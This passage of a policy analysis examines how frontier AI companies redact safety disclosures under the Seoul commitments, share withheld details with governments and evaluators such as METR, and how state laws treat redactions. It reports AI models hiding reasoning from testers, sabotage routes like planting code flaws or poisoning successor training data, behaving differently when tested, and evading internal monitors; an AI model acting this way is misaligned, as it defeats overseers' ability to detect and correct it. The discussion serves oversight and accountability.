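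Smaller signatories also differ. Cohere promises to document its models' capabilities, evaluation results and limitations, and METR quotes no grounds for withholding that documentation. Magic's clause provides for quarterly reports to its board on benchmark scores and progress with the framework, so the public depends on what Magic chooses to release. Counting redaction clauses is therefore a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI has one partly because it made a fairly detailed promise, and Google's 90-page report on Gemini 4 Argon went well beyond its 2025 clause.

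### What changes without the proportionality test

Suppose a company has two secret training methods that are equally valuable to a competitor. One only cuts costs, while the other also makes the model better at hiding its reasoning from safety testers. Under paragraph VII, the company could probably keep the first method secret but would have to disclose at least an outline of the second, because the public has much more to gain from knowing about it.

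Under a clause like OpenAI's, the company may redact both methods because both are intellectual property. The clause does not mention public benefit, so it makes no difference that disclosing the second method would benefit the public more. The Seoul exception requires a company to weigh the commercial sensitivity of the information against the public benefit of disclosing it, while the framework clause lets the company withhold whatever it has identified as worth protecting.

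The words "where necessary" in OpenAI's clause put some limit on how much the company can remove to protect a secret. If removing two technical sentences would protect its method, it has no good reason to remove the whole section. But the words do not establish when the public's need for the information should outweigh the company's need to protect the secret.

This also changes what a critic can usefully argue. Under paragraph VII, a critic can say that hospitals, regulators or other developers need a particular result, and the company has to respond. Under the framework, the critic has to argue that the result was not intellectual property or did not need to be redacted, which is hard to do without having seen it.

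The EU code, which has influenced the newer frameworks, does not restore the comparison with public benefit. Where companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, it lets them remove material to protect safety measures and "sensitive commercial information". Leaving out the comparison is easier to defend in the EU's case because a regulator receives the full framework. A company that copies the wording into a voluntary framework does not automatically provide the same check.

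### Whether a framework has to repeat the test

A company could reply that this interpretation puts too much weight on a few short sentences. It accepted the proportionality test when it signed the Seoul commitments, and its framework does not have to repeat every promise it has made elsewhere. A clause under which results "may be redacted" is compatible with a separate promise to redact them only when the harm would be disproportionate.

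There is good evidence for this reading. OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), two months before it published its redaction clause, that it "remains committed" to its Bletchley and Seoul promises. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI also considers whether its voluntary commitments call for telling outsiders about a safety incident, so it evidently recognises duties from other documents. Microsoft writes that its framework "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments, which is a reason to interpret the framework consistently with them.

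A company may also weigh the public interest without having written the test into its policy. Anthropic's policy already excluded "sensitive details" in October 2024, when the company published a list of seventeen planned security controls, including fake model weights to catch intruders. It said it had "carefully balanced the need for transparency" against the need to protect security details. The Seoul text requires roughly this kind of balancing, though the example concerns security rather than commercial secrets, which a company has more to gain from withholding.

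The reply is right about what the companies owe. A signatory cannot release itself from a public promise by writing a looser clause in its own policy, so paragraph VII remains the standard for judging an omission. The reply is less convincing about what happens inside the companies. OpenAI and Microsoft restated versions of both grounds for secrecy but left out the condition that limits them, and an employee who reads only the framework would not know that the condition exists.

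The framework's wording may also have more legal force than the Seoul promise. The Seoul commitments remain voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets this requirement. In it, OpenAI promises to publish "details" but doesn't specify how many.

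## Checking what governments and outside evaluators are told

Under the second sentence of paragraph VII, a company that relies on the exception should still share the details it withholds from the public with trusted actors, such as its home government.

The exception depends on companies sharing withheld material with governments or outside evaluators, because only someone who sees the material can check the company's reasons for withholding it. If a company withholds a list of weaknesses in its safeguards from the public, a government tester who receives the list can check whether the weaknesses are real, whether the company has fixed them, and whether part of the list could safely be published.

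### What companies should share

Companies "should" share these details only "as appropriate", so a company that shares nothing can argue that sharing was not appropriate in that case. The argument gets weaker each time the company uses it, because the word "still" implies that information too sensitive for the public should go to somebody.

Companies can choose from a wide range of recipients, including an evaluator such as METR or a foreign testing institute. They are meant to give advice as well as receive information. In AGORA's copy of the text, companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors (paragraph II) and consider evaluations by home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" (paragraph I).

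This information is about how the company carries out paragraphs I to VI. A tester with access to a finished model can measure what it does, but cannot learn how well the company guards the weights, what went wrong during training or why managers approved the release. For example, Belfield suggests that companies share how they will watch for unexpected capabilities during training. The public would want some reassurance about this, but the full details could expose weaknesses to hackers, so a company might publish an outline and give its government the rest.

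Belfield says governments could use such information to reserve staff to test a model when its training ends, help the company keep out spies and saboteurs, and check later whether the company did what it had planned. Belfield also argues that telling a government should not raise the competition-law concerns that arise when a few competitors exchange secrets privately, though some companies may worry that it would.

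When a model card leaves out a result, outsiders can rarely tell whether the company gave it to a government, because nobody has to announce such sharing. A statement that UK AISI tested the model does not settle this, since the institute may have received the model without the missing result.

### How testing agreements work

UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under an earlier name, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with three more signatories, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations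 before deployment and other research.

CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. An ordinary version may refuse to answer a question about nerve agents. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked, but testers need the less guarded version to find out what an attacker could obtain by getting past the safeguard.

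In some cases, UK AISI also gets access to more than the public version of a model. Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems in 2025.

Companies give governments and outside evaluators information and access voluntarily, so they decide what to provide and when. UK AISI, for example, received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Even "tested before release" is vague, since it could mean an afternoon with a chatbot or several weeks with internal versions and documents. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank's report on secure access for evaluators, begins its proposals for a shared approach with common language and tiers of access. Until companies adopt something like that, a reader should check how long the test lasted and which version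 the evaluator used.

Evaluators usually have to keep some of what they learn confidential. This protects trade secrets and stops dangerous findings from spreading, but it can also give the company control over what the evaluator publishes. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. It said this was not true of the other reports on its website. The approval requirement does not mean that OpenAI changed the findings, but readers could take it into account only because METR disclosed it.

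Government testers can publish unwelcome results. In 2026 UK AISI reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. But an institute that relies on voluntary access needs the company's goodwill to test the next model, so it has a reason to be tactful.

### When the tester is not the home government

Eleven of the twenty signatories are American and none is British, and in September 2026 this became more than a technicality.

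Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without first letting UK AISI test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations got access. This was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, linked the decision to broader worries about openness. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

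This did not breach paragraph VII. Anthropic may choose its trusted actors, and the American organisations are closer to its home government than UK AISI is. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, but not why a particular one is absent. The opening paragraph is more of a problem for Anthropic, because in it companies promised to give public reasons when their approach to any of the numbered paragraphs changes, and dropping a regular government tester could be such a change. ITPro could not confirm Anthropic's reasons and had received no reply from the company when it published.

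The exclusion was limited and temporary. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to the Financial Times. The cause could also be American policy. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The GPT-6 Astra test is evidence against a complete ban, since it took place about a month after the White House finished the framework. Outsiders cannot rule out a partial restriction without seeing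 the text.

Three signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese, and each can satisfy the second sentence of paragraph VII by informing the Chinese government. The Future of Life Institute describes Chinese rules from 2023 that require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report the incident to the authorities, but it notes that these rules are not directly about catastrophic risks. Zhipu told the institute that it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies for particular areas of risk, such as biology and cyberattacks. This is closer to the kind of reporting meant in the Seoul text, but the claim comes from the company's own survey answer.

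The government of the United Arab Emirates is not very independent of the country's two signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Technology Innovation Institute is part of a research council of the Abu Dhabi government, so a report to the state would in effect go to its owner. G42 is a company whose framework, as METR summarises it, covers biological threats and offensive hacking. If G42 gave details of its tests only to the Emirati government, it would comply with the text of the commitments, but British or Korean users of its models would learn nothing about them.

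The same is true of an American company that tells only the US government. The drafters chose home governments as their example, probably because a company trusts its own government most and has to obey its laws. But the effects of a dangerous model would reach other countries, and the text does not provide for governments to share what they learn with each other.

### What company frameworks promise governments

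Few frameworks contain a promise matching the second sentence of paragraph VII. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for commitments to notify governments about dangerous models. It found them at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not at OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate authorities where this will make frontier AI safer. This promise applies only when a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The Seoul text does not include several of these conditions. If a model reaches a threshold but Google considers its safeguards sufficient, the risk is no longer unmitigated and the promise does not apply. Google would then have no commitment under this clause to tell a government about the safeguards or why it trusts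 them, although these are the sort of details a company might withhold from the public.

The clause is useful as an emergency warning, but Paragraph VII is about routine disclosure. A company should share what it withholds from the public even when it believes everything is under control. A second opinion is most valuable then, because the company may be wrong.

Anthropic's promise was simpler and easier to check. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if it decided a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard (ASL-2). Anthropic first made that decision in May 2025, so the government should have received a notice then. The promise covered only the fact that a model needed stronger protection, not the details behind the decision. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so anyone relying on this promise should check whether the current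 version includes it.

A company without such a clause may still share information with its government. The institute's review found no such promise from OpenAI, but the company has had a testing agreement with the American government since 2024. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other. The institute found the details of how they use this agreement unclear.

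### The American access framework of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers that would make the government's early access to models more formal. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days.

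The order sets a maximum access period of 30 days, so a developer that gives access for two days stays within the limit. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public, though news summaries often describe it as 30 days before release. These partners are organisations that receive early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure, and the government helps to select them. They are different from the trusted actors in the Seoul text, who receive information in order to scrutinise the company.

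The framework is also narrower than the Seoul commitments. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The Seoul text requires an assessment of whether a model has crossed the company's own thresholds, but the public cannot make that assessment under the framework because its threshold is classified.

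Access comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. These are reasonable conditions for handing over an unreleased model, and they remove much of a company's excuse for not sharing with its home government. But the order does not require anyone to publish the results or confirm that a test took place.

#### Whether the framework is voluntary

The order rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress or an existing law. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and told the government who was in the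 group.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article on the framework, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. He thinks companies cannot freely refuse requests from a government that has just punished a competitor. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the dispute, which supports the view that companies now give early access under pressure.

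American signatories probably share more information with the US government than they did in 2024. They may be doing so because they fear export controls, and the Seoul commitments may have little to do with it. The government gets better information either way, but a company that shares under pressure may share only what the government asks for.

#### Why nobody outside can read it

The White House finished the framework by 1 August. It had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for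 AI model release*.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on the little-known site Bot Mutiny, gives the details and links to the government's letter. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework. It said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

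The government withheld the framework, which contains the rules for government access, from the public under exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the act. These cover classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged communications within government. The government did not cite exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information from companies.

The government may have good reasons to classify the test questions or the exact threshold. The reasons for hiding which companies take part or how long they give access seem weaker. Under paragraph VIII, a signatory should explain the government's role in assessing its models. It could also disclose its own participation or, if the framework forbids that, at least say that a government restriction applies.

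### Outside auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made new voluntary promises at the White House. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits, with an independent committee of each company's board to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

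The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This task only partly overlaps with the Seoul commitments. A model could work as intended and still help someone make a weapon, and an audit of the model would not necessarily show whether the company had followed its safety framework.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have standards to audit against, although they could spend January preparing.

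Neither Duball nor The Korea Herald mentions a duty to publish the audits. But under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, an auditor who assesses risks or checks whether a company follows its framework is an external actor, so the company must explain the auditor's role. From January 2027 a reader can reasonably ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine and who receives the report, and the exception does not cover those answers.

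### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also learn about a company by talking to its staff, and a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of who may talk to them. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

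OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

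The two accounts conflict on the reason for the dismissals but not on every point. Researchers whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what they may share, and a company can enforce a genuine rule too harshly. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what information METR received, what OpenAI's rules allowed and whether the company had enforced them the same way before.

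The Seoul commitments do not settle what employees may tell outside evaluators. METR can be a trusted actor under paragraph VII, but that paragraph is a promise by the company and gives individual employees no right to choose what to disclose. OpenAI is entitled to have rules about disclosure, and without such rules companies would probably let fewer evaluators in. The risk is that employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs will tell evaluators less than the rules permit. An evaluator would find this hard to notice because it would not know to ask about a problem it had never heard of.

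OpenAI could reduce the doubt by publishing its rules for contact with evaluators. The rules would reveal no trade secrets, and they would help show how METR takes part in assessing OpenAI's models, which OpenAI has already committed to explain to the public under paragraph VIII.

### Whether telling a government is enough

A reader who finds a worrying score in a model card can only complain about it, whereas a government can act on confidential information. It can test a model without its safeguards, compare the results with classified intelligence and press a company to delay a release, as one did with GPT-5.6.

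Private reporting can make a model safer without making the company accountable to the public. If a company gives CAISI a bad result and fixes the problem, the public still does not know whether the company kept its promises. Customers cannot take the problem into account, and other researchers cannot point out any flaws in the fix.

The government also has its own interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Officials who want their country to lead in AI may tolerate risks that the public would not. They may also be too harsh on a company they dislike, and the Trump administration has been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute. Conner warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it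 to the other. This is hypothetical, but the public could not rule it out while the list of trusted partners is secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics in its discussion of the June export controls.

Defenders of confidential sharing can argue that the public relies on inspectors in many other fields. For example, few people read the test data on a new medicine, and most are content that a regulator has. The comparison holds only partly, because a medicines regulator has legal powers to demand data, publishes its rules and announces its decisions. UK AISI depends on what companies choose to give it, and the rules of the American framework are secret.

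Confidential disclosure can replace publication for details that really are too dangerous or valuable to publish, if the recipient is competent and independent enough to object. It is a poor substitute for publishing the basic facts of a test. When a company writes only that it has "shared further details with government partners", the claim is unverified, and readers still need to know which government received the details, when, and whether they included the result missing from the model card.

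## Making a redaction checkable by outsiders

When a company shares withheld details with a government, its public documents often don't show that it did. A redaction can be easier to check. If the company marks what it removed and lets an independent reviewer read the original, readers of the public version get some evidence of whether the removal was justified.

A checkable redaction takes five steps, and each deals with a different weakness of the exception:

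1. Mark every gap where it occurs. Otherwise a reader cannot tell a redacted test result from a test that the company never ran.
2. State what kind of information is missing and why. The company then has to choose a ground, which other people can dispute.
3. Keep the full text. A regulator or a court may need it later, and the reason for secrecy may expire.
4. Show the full text to a reviewer who does not depend on the company, so that somebody else also weighs the harm against the benefit.
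5. Publish the reviewer's opinion on the redactions, including any disagreement.

A notice covering the first two steps could be as short as "60 words removed on how we filter training data, because competitors could copy the method" (an invented example). Only the fourth step has a near equivalent in the Seoul text, under which companies should share withheld details with trusted actors. Anthropic and METR have tried nearly the whole procedure since 2025.

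### Five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, a forerunner of the broader Risk Reports that its policy now requires. The report considers eight ways the model could act on its own to help bring about a catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

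The public version omits five passages, and a footnote at each gap gives the reason. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators applied four tests to the redactions:

- scope, meaning the general nature and extent of what is missing;
- justification, meaning whether the publicly stated reasons are right;
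- balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- materiality, meaning whether any missing passage bears on METR's own disagreements with the report.

Four of the footnotes give intellectual property as the reason for redaction. METR accepted these labels overall, but found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth footnote gives public safety as the reason, to which METR would have added "operational security".

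METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and do little to help the public understand the risk, but it thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of them with little downside.

These are modest corrections, but only someone with the full text could have made them. The mistaken label does not make that redaction improper under the Seoul commitments, because the exception covers any sensitive commercial information. The label would matter more under a law that protects only trade secrets. Redacting publishable information is a clearer problem, since the exception lets a company withhold only the part of a disclosure that would cause harm. METR did not identify the publishable passage, so outsiders cannot ask Anthropic for it specifically.

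METR's more serious criticisms were about the parts everyone could read. It thought the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. It also found very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

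The materiality test is useful here because METR reported that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. An outside researcher can therefore engage with most of this argument without seeing them.

### What METR learned by asking questions

METR learned at least as much from its questions as from its access to the redacted text. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported, and METR published this in its review. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but METR noted that it also made it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered problems.

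An earlier exchange had more serious implications. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's first attempt at this procedure, a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to hide them. Anthropic at first said that any pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

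The redactions in the pilot report covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data, trained its models and changed them between generations, as well as the status of some internal research. METR found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that no other passages had been cut.

Two of the redactions affected METR's assessment. One covered how much more computing power Anthropic had effectively used for Opus 4 than for its predecessor, and the other covered how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but recommended summarizing them. Readers of the final report therefore learn that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. This partial disclosure is reasonable because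 readers can see which part of the argument they have to take on trust.

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) explained its redactions in words close to the Seoul exception. It had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercial secrets to an extent "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic used almost the same sentence in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Both versions weigh public benefit only when the redacted text is commercial, which is the narrower reading of the Seoul text. METR, the reviewer, applied its balance test to both kinds of redaction, which was a stricter standard than Anthropic had set itself.

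### The limits of the reviews

METR could check Anthropic's answers only to a small extent. In the pilot, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, to find out whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed one by the time it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one volunteer's account is weak evidence about a whole company. METR also could not verify the computing estimates directly.

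Anthropic had some control over both reviews, which were covered by a non-disclosure agreement and needed its approval before publication. It changed nothing in the pilot review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

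Anthropic could also have blocked publication of the Opus 4.6 review. But it let METR announce that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. In future reviews, METR wants companies to have the right to redact material but not to block publication.

OpenAI's approval of a METR report raised a similar question. Sato, a METR employee, listed some of the cuts to the report in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They included details of the list of assumptions OpenAI had confirmed and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said no cut affected METR's conclusions or tone. Listing the cuts is good practice because a reviewer's report can have gaps too, and readers should be able to judge those gaps by the same standard.

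The timing of the outside review also matters. METR began reviewing the pilot report more than two months before publishing its review. Anthropic revised the draft in response, and METR's list of objections fell from 23 to 12. For Opus 4.6, the official review began the day after Anthropic published its report. METR (2026) released its findings on 12 March, so readers had the five footnotes for 30 days without an independent opinion on them.

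Anthropic set better terms in version 3.4 of its policy. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish freely, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. Anthropic will ask for comments within 30 days and may withhold text from the reviewer only for legal reasons. These terms apply to full external reviews, which the policy seldom requires.

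### Evidence that was never in the report

A redaction mark shows that the company removed something from a text. If it summarises its evidence from the start and keeps the details in its own files, no mark shows that it left them out.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's section had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster AI progress, and a staff survey. METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

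The survey was the most important evidence. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that five had initially given answers suggesting that it did. The company had then contacted those five to clarify their answers.

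METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR also found that the most sceptical answer on the form was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at zero would have ticked the same box.

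METR judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use. When METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, it expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

None of these problems involved a redaction, so a reader who checked the section for marked gaps would have found nothing wrong, even though its central sentence about the survey was inaccurate. Publishing the questions, possible answers and totals would have exposed the weakness without revealing trade secrets or dangerous information.

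### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. The report's redactions are harder to assess because nobody outside the company had published a review of them when it came out.

One redaction concerns the security of Anthropic's model weights. The report lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. It discloses that six of them have caveats, but not which six or what the caveats are. Without that disclosure, the list would have looked more reassuring than it should. Naming the six could show a thief where to look, so the redaction is probably justified. Anthropic could still have said whether the caveats were minor or serious.

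Anthropic also withheld descriptions of specific weaknesses in the system that monitors its models' behaviour inside the company, saying it wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a good reason, since a future model could learn from the descriptions how to avoid detection.

The most doubtful redaction removed an incident completely. Readers know something about the incident's importance because Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review the draft and published the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and that it finished in 24 minutes. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, the company could have published an abstract version, and "the public record is poorer"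 without one.

Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. It said two others would have deserved more detail if there had been time, but The Next Web reports no promise to restore the incident.

The model had broader access than METR had in its reviews, but it was assessing the company that made it, a conflict of interest acknowledged in its review. METR is independent but depends on what Anthropic decides to show it. A better arrangement would give an outside reviewer enough access to look for things the company had not mentioned.

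The Long-Term Benefit Trust had been able to request an outside review since April but had not done so. The company's own reviewer considered one incident important, and the public cannot read anything about it, which would have been a good reason to request a review.

Zvi (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much alarming information Anthropic had volunteered in its report. That favourable verdict depends on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Marked redactions cannot confirm this assumption, though it is more believable when a company admits to embarrassing failures.

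### How binding texts word the exception

Legislators have since written their own rules on redaction. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary but tied to the binding AI Act.

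| | Seoul commitments, paragraph VII | California, SB 53 | EU code, safety and security chapter | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for withholding | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Effectiveness of safety and security measures; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |
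| Weighed against public benefit? | Yes | No; the redaction must be "necessary" | No | No; the redaction must be "necessary" |
| Must the company explain the redaction? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | No | Yes, where possible |
| How long must it keep the full text? | Not stated | Five years | Not stated in the publication measure | While the model is deployed, plus five years (text of December 2025) |
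| Who receives more than the public? | Trusted actors ("should") | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives risk assessments | The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and model report | The state's financial regulator receives summaries of some risk assessments |
| Deadline for publishing a report on a model | None | By the time the company deploys it | None for the public summary | By the time the company deploys it |
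| Enforcement | None | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Through the AI Act | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The New York and California laws make redactions more visible than the Seoul text does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's duty to explain the nature and justification of redactions. California's SB 53 imposes a similar duty. If a company covered by SB 53 publishes a required document with an unexplained gap, critics can ask whether it has broken the law, not just a promise. The words "where possible" leave some room for vague explanations, but a company should nearly always be able to name the ground for a redaction.

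The state laws also define the commercial ground for redaction more narrowly, protecting trade secrets but not all commercially sensitive information. The Opus 4.6 passage that METR found to contain no intellectual property might have been hard to redact from a document that SB 53 requires.

SB 53 and Anthropic's own policy also differ on confidentiality agreements. Martinez, writing about the law, points out that developers often license material from other companies under such agreements. The law's redaction clause protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and compliance with federal or state law. A contract with a supplier is neither, so it may not justify a redaction by itself. Anthropic's policy accepts contractual obligations as a reason to redact, so the company may need to apply a stricter rule to its legally required documents than to its voluntary Risk Reports.

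Paragraph VII is still stricter in one respect, because SB 53, like OpenAI's redaction clause, does not require companies to weigh secrecy against public benefit. A redaction could therefore comply with California's law but break a signatory's Seoul promise. If a company withheld a result that was commercially sensitive but not a trade secret, it could keep its Seoul promise but break California's law.

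The rules on keeping the full text are useful only if somebody can ask for it later. LexBlog gives California's retention period as at least five years. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) says New York's original wording required developers to keep their safety protocol while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. The act has since been amended, so that period may have changed. Tying the period to deployment makes sense because evidence about a model's risks may emerge only after long use.

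A law can require developers to give information to the state without requiring them to hand over the redacted passages. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) says that developers must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services. Davis Polk reports that New York's financial regulator will receive quarterly summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models. Neither is the full text of a redacted safety framework. The EU's rule is stronger here because the AI Office receives the unredacted text.

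Some of what the states receive will stay confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services can pass these reports to the legislature and the federal government. Officials can therefore act on an incident that the public never hears about.

The laws also set a deadline. New York requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a model, and a system card with the required contents is enough, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A rule like this would have settled the argument over whether Google could publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro results 34 days after release. The maximum fines, which Mondaq compared before New York amended its act, are small for companies of this size, so a public finding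 that a company broke the law might harm it more than the fine.

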